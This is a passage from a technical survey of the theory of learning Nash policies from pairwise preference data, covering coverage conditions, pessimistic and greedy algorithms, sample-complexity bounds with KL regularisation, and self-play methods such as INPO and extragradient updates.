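In a preference game, single-strategy coverage can be useless. If one response beats every other response, the equilibrium pairs it with itself, and the learner already knows that each side of that comparison wins with probability 1/2. Unilateral coverage requires the dataset to contain comparisons between the winning response and each of the others. Checking single responses as opponents is enough because any random policy is a mixture of them.

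| Condition | One winner among 1,000 responses | The A–B–C game |
|---|---|---|
| Single-strategy | 0 pairs of different responses | 3 pairs |
| Unilateral | 999 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Uniform | 499,500 pairs | 3 pairs |

The conditions coincide for A–B–C because its Nash policy uses all three responses.

Cui and Du use two games that differ in one payoff to prove that the first condition isn't enough. The first player picks a row and receives the payoff shown, and the second player picks a column to try to keep that payoff low.

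| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the unknown payoff, for a₂ against b₁, is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. A dataset containing only the other three combinations, in equal numbers, covers both equilibria but is identical for the two games. Any strategies the learner returns therefore have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, however many samples it has.

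In each game, the data lack only one deviation from the equilibrium, and the coverage ratios for all other deviations are bounded. Cui and Du conclude that no weaker coverage condition is sufficient. Zhong and colleagues concurrently proposed a similar condition for games with linear structure.

Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. Cui and Du's algorithm, pessimistic Nash value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each state it keeps two tables of estimated payoffs. It lowers one and raises the other by confidence widths, which are large for rarely seen actions, and solves both as ordinary matrix games. The first player takes its strategy from the lowered table and the second from the raised one, so each plans for the worst case consistent with the data.

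Let C* be the largest ratio between the probability of a state and pair of actions when one player follows the equilibrium, and its probability in the data. With S states, and A and B actions for the two players, a refined version of the algorithm reaches a duality gap of ε with about

C*·S·A·B·H³/ε²

samples. The simplest confidence widths give H⁵ in place of H³. Single-player problems are a special case, and they already require C*·S·H³/ε², so only the factor AB could be unnecessary. It enters because equilibria may be mixed. In games where the players take turns, a pure equilibrium always exists and the factor disappears. Whether it can also be removed for simultaneous moves was an open question.

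Even a fixed dataset with full coverage can be less efficient than choosing comparisons during learning. For one prompt with K responses and uniformly random pairs, Cui and Du's bound for uniform coverage is about K²/ε² comparisons, compared with K·log K/ε² for sparring.

### A pessimistic algorithm for preference data

Ye and colleagues brought pessimism to preference data in the KL-regularised game, as the offline half of their work. Their algorithm has three steps:

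1. Fit a preference function P̂ to the n comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate in the class 𝒫 whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the data, are at most L = log(|𝒫|/δ). With high probability the true preference function is among them.
3. Evaluate each policy by its lowest payoff over all remaining candidates and all opponents, with the KL penalties included. Return the policy for which this lowest payoff is highest.

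A short argument explains why the data must cover the Nash policy and its opponents, but not every pair of policies. Write J_low(π, π′) for the lowest payoff that any remaining candidate gives π against π′. The true payoff is at least J_low, so the returned policy π̂ does at least as well in reality as its pessimistic evaluation suggests. That evaluation is in turn at least as high as that of the Nash policy π⋆, since the algorithm could have returned π⋆. Let π̃ be the opponent against which π⋆ has its lowest J_low. Then

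worst payoff of π̂ ≥ J_low(π⋆, π̃) = J(π⋆, π̃) − error(π⋆, π̃) ≥ 1/2 − error(π⋆, π̃).

The last step holds because π⋆ wins with probability at least 1/2 against any policy. The errors of P̂ on matches involving π̂ no longer appear, leaving only the uncertainty about the match between π⋆ and π̃. But π̃ depends on the data and could be any policy, so a guarantee requires data that is informative about π⋆ against all opponents.

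Ye and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C. For each opponent and each candidate P, take the average difference between P and P̂ in the match between π⋆ and that opponent. Square it and divide by the mean squared difference between P and P̂ on pairs drawn like those in the data. C is the largest such ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ (leaving aside small adjustments to constants), the returned policy's one-sided suboptimality is at most

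4·√(2·C·L/n).

Setting this equal to ε gives n = 32·C·L/ε². With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, n is about 215,000·C comparisons. β doesn't appear in the bound, as in the online theorem.

Everything therefore depends on C. Ye and colleagues expect it to be extremely large for language models because they report density ratios above e²⁵ and a KL divergence of 456. They obtained the KL divergence on 15,000 prompts, treating the larger Gemma model as if it had collected data for training the smaller one.

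However, these figures are about the probabilities of responses, while C is about errors in predicted win rates. Density ratios can be far larger than C when the class has structure. In the two-feature linear class that illustrated the eluder dimension, suppose half the data have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). For a new pair with features (1, 1), the density ratio is infinite, but C is at most 4 because the data determine both unknowns. Large density ratios therefore show only that coverage can't come from the data alone. It would have to come from how the preference model generalises, which Ye and colleagues did not measure.

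New data gave better results in their experiments. A model trained for three rounds with fresh comparisons won 78% of the time against one trained offline with the same IPO loss. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the offline model. The tournament that selected its responses may explain part of the gap.

The paper's appendix contains two refinements. The first replaces the set of candidates with a penalty for uncertain pairs. The coverage coefficient is then at least as large as before, but the bound gains a negative term, −β·KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂). Since suboptimality can't be negative, this term limits how far the learned policy can be from the Nash policy. The second refinement relaxes coverage of the opponents. If the data cover some opponent that is nearly as damaging to π⋆ as π̃ in the pessimistic evaluation, that opponent can replace π̃ in the bound,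 with the difference in damage added.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

Cui and Du's two games don't settle the matter for preferences, because their players have different roles and payoffs. In a preference game the players are interchangeable and every response ties with itself, which might have made learning easier. Huang and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Their theorem gives two preference functions and a data-collecting policy such that:

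- in each case, the data cover some Nash policy within a factor of 2;
- the learner knows that one of these two functions is the true one;
- for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two cases.

They measure preferences by margins, which here means the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Margins run from −1 to 1, twice the range of win rates, so their 1/8 corresponds to a duality gap of 1/16 in win rates.

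The construction has four responses, a, b, c and d, and two cases that differ only in how d compares with the others. The data contain only a, b and c, which all tie with each other, so the data look the same in both cases. In the first case, d ties with a, always beats b and always loses to c, so always choosing a never loses on average. In the second, d ties with b and always beats a and c, so always choosing b never loses on average.

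The constant in the theorem is conservative because it comes from a general inequality for telling two hypotheses apart. A direct calculation for these four responses shows that, for any policy, there is a rival that beats it in one of the two cases by a margin of at least 1/4, or a win rate of at least 62.5%. The learner does best by playing b half the time and c and d a quarter each.

Three responses are enough to build the same kind of trap. Suppose the data compare only a and b, in equal numbers, and the two tie. There are two possible worlds:

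- In world 1, a beats c with probability 0.75, and b always loses to c.
- In world 2, b beats c with probability 0.75, and a always loses to c.

"Always a" is a Nash policy in world 1, and "always b" is one in world 2. Responses a and b each make up half the data, so the data cover the Nash policy within a factor of 2 in either world. But in world 2, a learner that picks a loses to c every time.

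Mixing responses reduces the worst-case loss but can't eliminate it. If a policy plays a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, the margin of c over it is q − p/2 in world 1 and p − q/2 in world 2. These average (p + q)/4, or (1 − r)/4, so c wins by at least that much in one of the worlds. Playing c more often lowers this figure, but it also raises the margin by which a beats the policy in world 1 and b beats it in world 2, which is r/2. The policy's worst margin of defeat is therefore at least the larger of (1 − r)/4 and r/2, which is smallest at r = 1/3, where both equal 1/6. Every policy thus loses to some rival by at least 1/6 in one of the worlds, meaning the rival wins at least 58.3% of the time. Playing each response a third of the time limits the worst loss to exactly 1/6.

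No strict cycle is needed. In world 1, a beats c and c beats b, while a and b tie.

The trap can't arise under Bradley-Terry. A tie between a and b means equal rewards, so both have the same win rate against c. If c loses to them, a and b are equally good and the learner can pick either. If c beats them, c is the best response and the data don't cover it, so a guarantee that assumes coverage of the best policy doesn't apply.

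A learner that can choose its comparisons needs only five comparisons of c with a or b, picked at random, to identify the world with probability above 98%. A fixed dataset that rarely includes c can also suffice if it is large enough. If c makes up one response in a thousand, a dataset needs about 2,500 comparisons on average to include five of c with a or b. The unilateral coverage ratio for the winner against c is then about 2,000.

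Some later offline guarantees require only about 1/ε comparisons, but they apply to the KL-regularised game and assume broader coverage than the theorem does, so they do not contradict it.

### Between single-policy and unilateral coverage

Huang and colleagues also looked for a condition weaker than unilateral coverage that still allows learning. Their algorithm, iterative χPO, is meant to learn the Nash policy of the game without a KL penalty. It first fits a preference function to the n labelled comparisons by least squares. It then trains a policy by self-play, using the fitted function instead of new labels.

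The policy starts at the reference. In each round, the reward of a response is its fitted margin over a response drawn from the current policy. The update favors high reward but applies two penalties. One combines the chi-squared and KL divergences from the reference, and the other keeps the new policy close to the previous one, since self-play needs small steps when preferences can cycle. The update is a regression on m unlabelled pairs drawn from the reference, so it needs no search over opponents or candidate preference functions. The output is the average of all T policies.

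The chi-squared penalty keeps π(y|x)/ref(y|x) below about 1 + 1/β for each intermediate policy. With a KL penalty alone, the ratio could grow exponentially in 1/β. The fitted preference function therefore has to be accurate only for policies fairly close to the data.

The theorem assumes that the preference class ℒ contains the true function and that the policy class Π contains the exact solution of every update. Let V be a bound on the outputs of the regression. For any C of at least 1, call a rival covered if its chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most C on every prompt. Then, with high probability and up to constants, the duality gap is at most

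shortfall(C) + C·[V·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||ℒ|/δ)/√n].

The shortfall is how much better the best rival of the learned policy does than the best covered rival. A larger C counts more rivals as covered, which lowers the shortfall but multiplies the estimation error. The bound holds for every C at once, so it holds for the C that best balances the two. When the shortfall is zero for some C and unlabelled pairs are plentiful, the bound shows that about C²/ε² labelled comparisons are enough, ignoring logarithms.

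The data therefore need to cover only one opponent that exploits the learned policy nearly as well as the strongest opponent does. Suppose the A–B–C game has a fourth response, D, that does worse than C against every response. If the data contain A, B and C equally often and never D, unilateral coverage fails because the data never compare the Nash policy's responses with D. But D is never a stronger opponent than C, so the shortfall is zero at C = 1 and the guarantee holds.

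The shortfall can't fall to zero in the three-response trap. A learner that splits its play evenly between a and b ties with every covered rival but loses to c by a margin of 1/4 in both worlds, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing better. Ye and colleagues' refined bound relaxes the coverage requirement in a similar way, but it compares opponents of the Nash policy, while Huang and colleagues' bound compares opponents of the policy the learner returns.

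Huang and colleagues describe their algorithm as needing only standard supervised learning, unlike the max-min search of Ye and colleagues, but it still requires a lot of training. The theorem sets the number of training rounds to T = mn/(nV² + m), with V at least 2. For 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled pairs and V = 2, the algorithm trains for 20,000 rounds and returns a mixture of 20,000 models.

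The coverage condition also cannot be checked from the dataset, because the shortfall depends on how uncovered responses would perform against the learned policy. A response missing from the dataset could be as harmless as D or as damaging as c, and only comparisons that include it can show which it is.

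## Logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus, 2025

In 2025 Wu and colleagues proved that learning in the KL-regularised game requires neither the uncertainty-seeking opponent that Ye and colleagues used for online learning nor the worst-case estimates they used for fixed data. The learner can instead use greedy sampling, which means treating its current estimate of the preferences as correct and playing the resulting Nash policy. Its regret grows like log T instead of √T. With a fixed dataset, the same approach needs about 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Earlier work had reached these rates only with observed rewards or Bradley-Terry preferences, and its algorithms relied on optimism or pessimism.

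Both rates apply to the regularised game, and the bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

### The greedy algorithm

The learner starts with the reference policy as its current policy. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the preference oracle which response is better.
3. Refit the preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
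4. Compute the Nash policy of the KL-regularised game under P̂ and make it the current policy.

The algorithm uses no confidence widths and doesn't search for an informative opponent, but step 4 still requires a minimax oracle. The repeated substitution that Wu and colleagues used in their simulations works at β = 1, but in the A–B–C game with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, it cycles instead of converging.

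The self-play method of *Beyond Pessimism* fixes this by taking smaller steps. Step t moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the way towards the best reply. After N steps, the duality gap of the last policy is within order 1/(β√N) of the gap at the exact equilibrium of the fitted game, so the method doesn't need to average over past policies.

### Why a greedy learner keeps exploring

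The proof relies on a bound that follows from the equilibrium formula. A regularised Nash policy gives every response a probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. This is because the exponential in the formula and Z(x), its average over responses from the reference policy, both lie between 1 and e^(1/β). The bound holds for the Nash policy of any preference function, whether or not that function is accurate.

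The same argument applies to the best reply to any opponent. A greedy learner therefore keeps playing every response that the reference policy plays, however badly it misjudges some of them. An opponent that plays its best reply can't put much probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Without the penalty, neither is true, because a Nash policy can put all its probability on one response.

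The learner in the earlier example gets stuck on A after 20 misleading comparisons of A with C. If it estimates P(A beats C) at 0.55 and has the other two win rates right, then with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, its greedy policy plays A 65% of the time, B 6% and C 29%. Each comparison pairs a response from this policy with one from the reference policy, so about 31% of the comparisons are between A and C, and the learner soon corrects its estimate.

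The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. A response could in principle drop to 1/22,000 of its reference probability at β = 0.1, and to e^(−100) at β = 0.01. Actual equilibria can be much closer to the reference. In the true A–B–C game at β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of the three responses are 1.30, 0.44 and 1.25 times their reference probabilities.

### How errors become squared errors

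Consider one round. Let π̂ be the learner's policy and π† the true best reply to it, as in the analysis of the enhancer. Let π‡ be the true best reply to π†. Against π†, π‡ does at least as well as the true Nash policy, which gets at least 1/2. So

1/2 − J(π̂, π†) ≤ J(π‡, π†) − J(π̂, π†).

The left-hand side is the learner's suboptimality. On the right, both policies face the same opponent, π†, so the difference is a shortfall in an ordinary reward problem with a KL penalty, where response y has reward r(y) = P(y beats π†). The best policy for this problem is π‡, proportional to ref·exp(r/β). The learner's policy has the same form, but with r̂(y) = P̂(y beats π̂) in place of r.

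Wu and colleagues show that using r̂ instead of r costs at most

(1/β) · average of (r̂(y) − r(y))²,

where the average is over responses from a policy of the same form whose reward is a mixture of r and r̂. The error is squared because the regularised payoff is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum loses very little.

For example, suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. A learner that overrates one of them by 0.1 plays it 52.5% of the time and loses 0.00125. If it overrates the response by 0.01, the loss is a hundred times smaller. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error, because an error just large enough to reverse the order of two responses makes the learner pick the worse one every time.

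r̂ differs from r because P̂ may be wrong about how y does against π̂, and because π̂ and π† are different opponents. Both policies are best replies to π̂, with π̂ computed under P̂ and π† under P. Their formulas therefore differ only through errors in P̂, and the two policies move closer together as those errors shrink.

The remaining step is to relate these errors to the learner's data. The proof uses the errors on responses from π̂, π† and the policies in between, while the learner compares responses from π̂ with responses from the reference policy. All these policies assign each response a probability within a factor e^(1/β) of the reference policy's, so the average squared error on the comparisons used in the proof is at most some power of e^(1/β) times the average on the learner's own comparisons.

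The √T argument used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn a bound on squared errors into a bound on regret. Here the regret is already a sum of squared errors, so that step is unnecessary. With d again the eluder dimension, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

e^(1/β) · d · log(|𝒫|T/δ).

The eluder dimension can itself grow with T. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts it at order K·log T for a bandit with K options, so "logarithmic" regret can mean a power of log T.

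### The size of the constant

The theorem's e^(1/β) is shorthand. The full proof gives a constant of

(4/β) · e^(3/β) · (4e^(6/β)/β² + 1),

which is about 130,000 at β = 1 and 2 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.1. A single round can add at most 1 to the regret, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With β = 1, a million candidate functions, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, that takes about 45 million rounds. It takes about 8 trillion rounds for the logarithmic bound to fall below √(T·d·log(|𝒫|T/δ)).

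Under Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues obtain a constant of 4e^(2/β + 1)/β for greedy sampling, or about 80 at β = 1. The constant for general preferences is larger mostly because the hardest opponent changes with the learner's policy, while a reward does not. Accounting for this adds several more factors of e^(1/β) in the proof.

In the reward setting, an optimistic algorithm has logarithmic regret with a factor of only 1/β, so the exponential factor in the bound there comes from dropping the bonus. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether greedy sampling needs this factor. In 2026 Nan and colleagues obtained a bound without it for preference games, but their algorithm seeks out the most uncertain opponent instead of sampling greedily.

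Their simulations suggest that the true regret is much closer to that of optimistic methods than the constants imply. They used games with six possible responses. They described each prompt and response by five random numbers between 0 and 1 and computed win rates from a 5 × 5 × 5 table of random parameters. They set β to 1 and ran each experiment five times. For comparison, they chose the second response by tournament, as Ye and colleagues had done in place of the enhancer. All the methods had similar regret curves, with greedy sampling slightly higher than the optimistic versions. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3.

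These games were easy, however. Each win rate is computed from two nearly equal sums of 125 positive random terms. By a rough calculation from the published settings, win rates have a standard deviation of less than two percentage points around one half. If the reference policy is uniform, a learner that never updated would lose at most about 0.0001 per round. The results agree with the theorem but don't show whether greedy sampling explores enough when preferences are strong or β is small.

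### Greedy learning from a fixed dataset

The offline version fits P̂ to the dataset and returns the Nash policy of the fitted game. Wu and colleagues prove that its one-sided suboptimality is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of comparisons reaches

n = (8/β) · (e^(2/β) + 4e^(8/β)/β²) · C · log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε.

C is their coverage coefficient for a pair of policies, and here both are the reference policy. If the reference policy generated both responses in each comparison, C is about 1.

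At β = 1, the factor in front of C is about 95,000. With C = 1, a million candidates, and ε and δ both at 0.05, the theorem requires about 32 million comparisons. The pessimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues requires about 215,000 times its own coverage coefficient. If the two coefficients were equal, the theorem's 1/ε bound would be smaller only for ε below about 0.0003. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.8 × 10³⁹, so the theorem has no practical use there. For the same method under Bradley-Terry, the factor is 6e^(2/β + 1)/β, or 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1.

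Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage, but it differs from the condition that Huang and colleagues proved insufficient. In the impossibility result, the data cover a Nash policy but omit a response that a rival can use. Wu and colleagues instead require the data to cover the reference policy on both sides of the comparison. The penalty keeps both the Nash policy and a rival's best reply within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy, so the data cover every match between them within a factor of C·e^(2/β).

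In the three-response trap, the data contain only comparisons between a and b. If the reference policy sometimes gives c, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the reference policy never gives c, a rival that plays it incurs an infinite penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives c one time in a thousand and also generates the data. Then C is 1, and the theorem requires no more comparisons than if c were common. Suppose also that the learner always plays a, and that c always beats a. Without a penalty, a rival that switches to c raises its win rate by 0.5. With the penalty, its best reply gains only 0.0007 at β = 1 and 0.014 at β = 0.1, but 0.16 at β = 0.05 and 0.43 at β = 0.01. The learner therefore needs to know little about c under strong regularisation but more under weak regularisation, and the exponential factor in the theorem has to account for this difference.

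### Replacing the exponential with broader coverage

*Beyond Pessimism* also fits the preferences and returns the Nash policy of the fitted game, but it assumes unilateral coverage. Its bound on the duality gap is of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|𝒫|/δ)/n,

where C_uni is the unilateral coverage coefficient. The bound contains no exponential because its proof doesn't convert every policy into the reference policy.

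The central step is short for a preference game. For one prompt, write π̂ and π⋆ as vectors of probabilities, and let G be the matrix of true margins, P(y beats y′) − 1/2, with Ĝ as its estimate. By the equilibrium formula, β·log(π̂/ref) equals Ĝπ̂ plus a constant, and β·log(π⋆/ref) equals Gπ⋆ plus a constant. Subtract the second equation from the first and take the inner product with π̂ − π⋆. The constants disappear, leaving

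β·[KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)] = (π̂ − π⋆)·Ĝ(π̂ − π⋆) + (π̂ − π⋆)·(Ĝ − G)π⋆.

The first term on the right is zero because the estimated margin of y over y′ is always the negative of the estimated margin of y′ over y. Only errors in win rates against π⋆ remain. If none of these errors exceeds E, the absolute differences between the probabilities in π̂ and π⋆ sum to at most E/β. The learner therefore needs accurate data on matches that involve the Nash policy, which unilateral coverage provides. Since the payoff is flat near its maximum, the duality gap is again proportional to the squared error. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof bounds the gap by (2/β + 10/β³)·E², where the factor multiplying E² is 12 at β = 1 and about 10,000 at β = 0.1.

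However, unilateral coverage includes rivals that the penalty would make unattractive. If c makes up one response in a thousand, C_uni can be about 2,000 even though C is 1. Ignoring the remaining constants, the bound's leading factor at β = 1 is then 12 × 2,000 = 24,000, compared with 95,000 for Wu and colleagues. At β = 0.1 it is about 20 million, compared with 1.8 × 10³⁹. For a language model, this bound can be the larger one, because some responses have such small reference probabilities that C_uni could exceed even Wu and colleagues' exponential factors, unless the preference model generalises well across responses.

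The fast rate extends from single responses to games with many steps. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a duality gap of order 1/n for these games with a KL penalty, compared with order 1/√n for Cui and Du's pessimistic algorithm without the penalty.

It doesn't require one player's gain to be the other's loss either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, consider m players who each have their own payoffs. Their algorithm fits every player's payoffs by least squares and returns a regularised Nash equilibrium of the fitted game. The players' total gain from deviating is then of order

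(m/β) · e^(m/β) · C · log(|𝒬|/δ)/n,

where |𝒬| is the number of candidate payoff functions. The exponential is back, and it grows with the number of players. For ten players at β = 1 it is about 22,000. The data must cover every case in which one player does anything at all while the others follow the reference policy. Chen and Zhang point out that this condition can be checked, because the reference policy is known in advance and the equilibrium is not.

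Chen and Zhang's proof relies on the players randomising independently. A player's exploitability is the value of its best reply minus the value of its current policy. An error in the fitted payoffs affects both values, but under independence its first-order effects cancel, leaving only squared errors. The cancellation fails for coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their choices, and Chen and Zhang get only a 1/√n rate for these. This matters in practice because Nash equilibria of general-sum games are intractable to compute in the worst case, while simple learning dynamics find coarse correlated ones. Two-player preference games avoid this limitation because their Nash policies are easier to compute.

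### Why the √T lower bound still holds

Logarithmic regret seems to contradict the √T lower bound for dueling bandits. It doesn't, because the two results use different payoffs.

In the hard game behind the lower bound, one of K responses has a margin of Δ = √(K/T) over each of the others. If K is 100 and T is one million, Δ is 0.01. A learner that always plays uniformly at random loses about 0.0099 per round to the best response, or 9,900 in total.

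With a KL penalty added, using a uniform reference and β = 0.1, a rival that always plays the best response gains 0.0099 but incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. It does better by shifting only slightly towards that response, which gains about Δ²/(2βK), or 0.000005, per round. The uniform learner's regret over a million rounds is therefore about 5. The learner still has not identified the best response, but doing so would barely improve its regularised objective.

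Ji and colleagues determined when regret grows logarithmically with T and when it grows as √T in a bandit with K options and visible rewards. If β is at least √(K/T), an optimistic algorithm has regret of order K·log²T/β, ignoring other logarithms, and no algorithm can do better than order K·log T/β. If β is smaller, the upper and lower bounds are both of order √(KT), up to logarithms, the same as without a penalty. In the example, the change occurs at β = 0.01. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not achieve the best possible ordinary regret.

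*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same pattern for fixed datasets. With S prompts, A responses and coverage C of the best policy, the error is of order √(SAC/n) until n reaches about SAC/β², and of order SAC/(βn) after that.

The fast rate begins only once the error (offline) or the average regret per round (online) falls below β. A developer who uses β = 0.01 and accepts an error of ε = 0.05 would stop before the penalty sped up learning.

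### Converting to the game without a penalty

Suppose the developer cares about raw win rates and uses the penalty only to make learning easier. If a policy π has regularised suboptimality of at most ε/2, then J(π, π′) is at least 1/2 − ε/2 for every rival π′. Writing out the penalties gives

P(π beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε/2 − β·KL(π′ ‖ ref) + β·KL(π ‖ ref).

The last term can only lower the bound, so it can be dropped. If no rival policy's KL divergence from the reference exceeds B, the raw suboptimality is at most ε/2 + βB. Choosing β = ε/(2B) makes this bound ε. With K responses and a uniform reference, B is log K.

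This inequality can be loose. In the A–B–C game, it allows the exact regularised equilibrium at β = 0.1 a raw suboptimality of up to 0.11, while the true figure is 0.017. But any guarantee based on it requires β to shrink in proportion to ε, so the result depends on how the sample complexity grows with 1/β:

| Bound in the regularised game | Raw win rates, with β = ε/(2B) |
|---|---|
| 1/ε², with no β | 1/ε² |
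| 1/(β·ε) | B/ε² |
| 1/(β³·ε) | B³/ε⁴ |
| e^(1/β)/ε | e^(2B/ε)/ε |

The first row is the rate of Ye and colleagues, whose bounds don't contain β and so need no adjustment. The second row has the best dependence on β possible in a bandit with observed rewards, and its rate is again 1/ε². The third row is the rate of *Beyond Pessimism*, which becomes worse than that of plain pessimism.

The last row uses the headline factor from Wu and colleagues. For K responses, e^(2B/ε) equals K^(2/ε). With ten responses and ε = 0.05, this is 10⁴⁰, while B/ε² is about 900.

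Similarly, the raw regret is at most the regularised regret plus T·β·B. If the regularised regret is c·log T/β, the best choice of β gives a bound on raw regret of order √(c·B·T·log T). If the regularised regret is instead proportional to e^(1/β), β can't fall much faster than 1/log T, and the bound is of order B·T/log T. Halving the bound on average regret per round then requires squaring the number of rounds.

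Greedy sampling is therefore an improvement for a developer who wants the regularised equilibrium at a fixed, fairly large β, but these bounds don't imply that it finds an unregularised Nash policy faster.

### Judging only the top response

The constants may also look pessimistic because regularised regret is a strict measure, which is zero only when every response has the right probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead measures whether the fitted model ranks the right response first. The learner still collects data with its randomised policy, but this measure does not penalise that exploration.

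Most of the paper assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a minimum reward gap between the best response and the rest. Under these conditions, the total loss of a greedy online learner stays bounded however long it runs, and a learner with data from the reference policy needs only about log(1/ε) comparisons. In simulations with six responses, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100.

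An appendix extends the online result to general preferences, for finitely many responses and candidate functions. Kang scores each response by its win rate against the regularised Nash policy and compares the response with the highest true score to the one that the fitted model ranks first. Both responses in each comparison now come from the current policy. With M candidates, the probability that the fitted model picks a worse response after t rounds is at most

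(M − 1) · e^(−κt), where κ = h·e^(−2/β).

Here h measures how far the true win rates are from those of the most similar candidate that would pick a worse response. The proof again uses the bounded ratio, which ensures that every pair keeps at least e^(−2/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Evidence against each wrong candidate therefore accumulates at a steady rate, so the loss per round falls exponentially and its sum is finite.

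That sum can still be large. With a million candidates and h = 0.01, the bound on the error probability drops below 5% after about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and after about 800 billion at β = 0.1. For an infinite class, h can be zero because some wrong candidates may be arbitrarily close to the truth.

With cyclic preferences, a learner can also do perfectly on this measure and still be easy to beat. In the A–B–C game with a uniform reference, the highest-scoring response is A at both β = 1 and β = 0.1, but a learner that always gives A loses to C 60% of the time. At β = 0.01, the highest-scoring response is C, which loses to B 70% of the time.

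## When self-play fails to explore, and what repairs it, 2026

Greedy sampling, like most algorithms with good regret bounds, fits an explicit preference function and relies on a minimax oracle. Developers who train language models towards a Nash policy usually do neither. They sample answers from the model, have a judge compare them, train the model directly on the labelled pairs, and repeat for a few rounds. The only exploration comes from the randomness of the model's answers.

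Nan and colleagues proved in 2026 that self-play can explore far too little. In a game with three responses, the standard method can stay at its starting policy for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially in 1/β. They also proposed two algorithms that avoid this exponential growth and tested a simplified version on a language model.

### Mirror descent against oneself

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced the method that Nan and colleagues analyse, known as INPO. It is based on mirror descent, which improves a policy in small steps. For a single prompt and a current policy π, the exact update makes the new probability of each response y proportional to

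ref(y)^(ηβ) · π(y)^(1−ηβ) · exp(η·P(y beats π)).

Here η is a step size, though some papers use η for 1/β instead. The exponential gives more weight to responses that do well against the current policy, and the first factor pulls the result towards the reference policy. Any policy that the update leaves unchanged satisfies the equilibrium formula for π⋆, so the method can converge only to the regularised Nash policy.

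At η = 1/β, the middle factor disappears and the update becomes the full best reply. Repeating this update leads to cycling in the A–B–C game at β = 0.1. From a uniform start in that game, the full best reply plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.69, 0.13 and 0.18, while the update with η = 1 moves only to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.32.

The update requires the win rate of each response against the whole current policy, which the learner doesn't know. INPO gets around this by comparing two responses, y and y′. Taking the logarithm of the update for each and subtracting cancels the unknown normalising factor, which leaves

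h(y, y′) = η·[P(y beats π) − P(y′ beats π)].

h is the new policy's log-ratio for the two responses, log(π_new(y)/π_new(y′)), minus the sum of ηβ times the reference policy's log-ratio and (1 − ηβ) times the current policy's.

If y and y′ are both random draws from the current policy, each also serves as a random opponent for the other. One label therefore gives noisy but unbiased information about the difference in their win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the average of

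(h(winner, loser) − η/2)²

gives exactly the mirror descent update. At η = 1/β this is the IPO loss that Ye and colleagues used for self-play. In each round, INPO samples pairs from its current policy, gets labels from the oracle and minimises this loss.

The original INPO experiments trained a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model for three rounds. With labels from a pairwise preference model, INPO reached a win rate of 41.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.5% for iterative DPO. With labels from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the win rates were 37.5% and 28.3%. A reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, so most of INPO's advantage must come from something other than handling them.

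### Rates that count updates

With exact win rates, INPO's average policy has a duality gap of order 1/√T after T updates. The proof assumes that the updated policies never drift too far from the reference policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that nobody has verified this assumption.

Optimistic mirror descent converges faster by taking an extra step that assumes the next round's win rates will equal the last round's. This assumption is good in self-play because the opponent is the learner's own policy, which changes only slightly between rounds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that the extra step improves the duality gap to order 1/T in the game without a KL penalty. Despite its name, the method doesn't seek out uncertain responses.

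Extragradient methods take a trial step, then return to the original policy and update it using win rates against the trial policy. This makes the error in the regularised game shrink by a constant factor per update. If ηβ is 0.01, about 460 updates reduce the error bound a hundredfold, whereas a method with a 1/√T rate must multiply its number of updates by 10,000 for the same improvement.

| Method | KL penalty in the game | Error after T updates | Policy with the guarantee |
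|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | 1/√T | Average |
| Optimistic mirror descent | No | 1/T | Average |
| Extragradient (EGPO) | Yes | (1 − ηβ)^T | Last |

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also proves a constant-factor rate. Guarantees for the last policy matter because the practical versions of INPO and optimistic mirror descent return that policy, while their duality-gap bounds cover the average policy.

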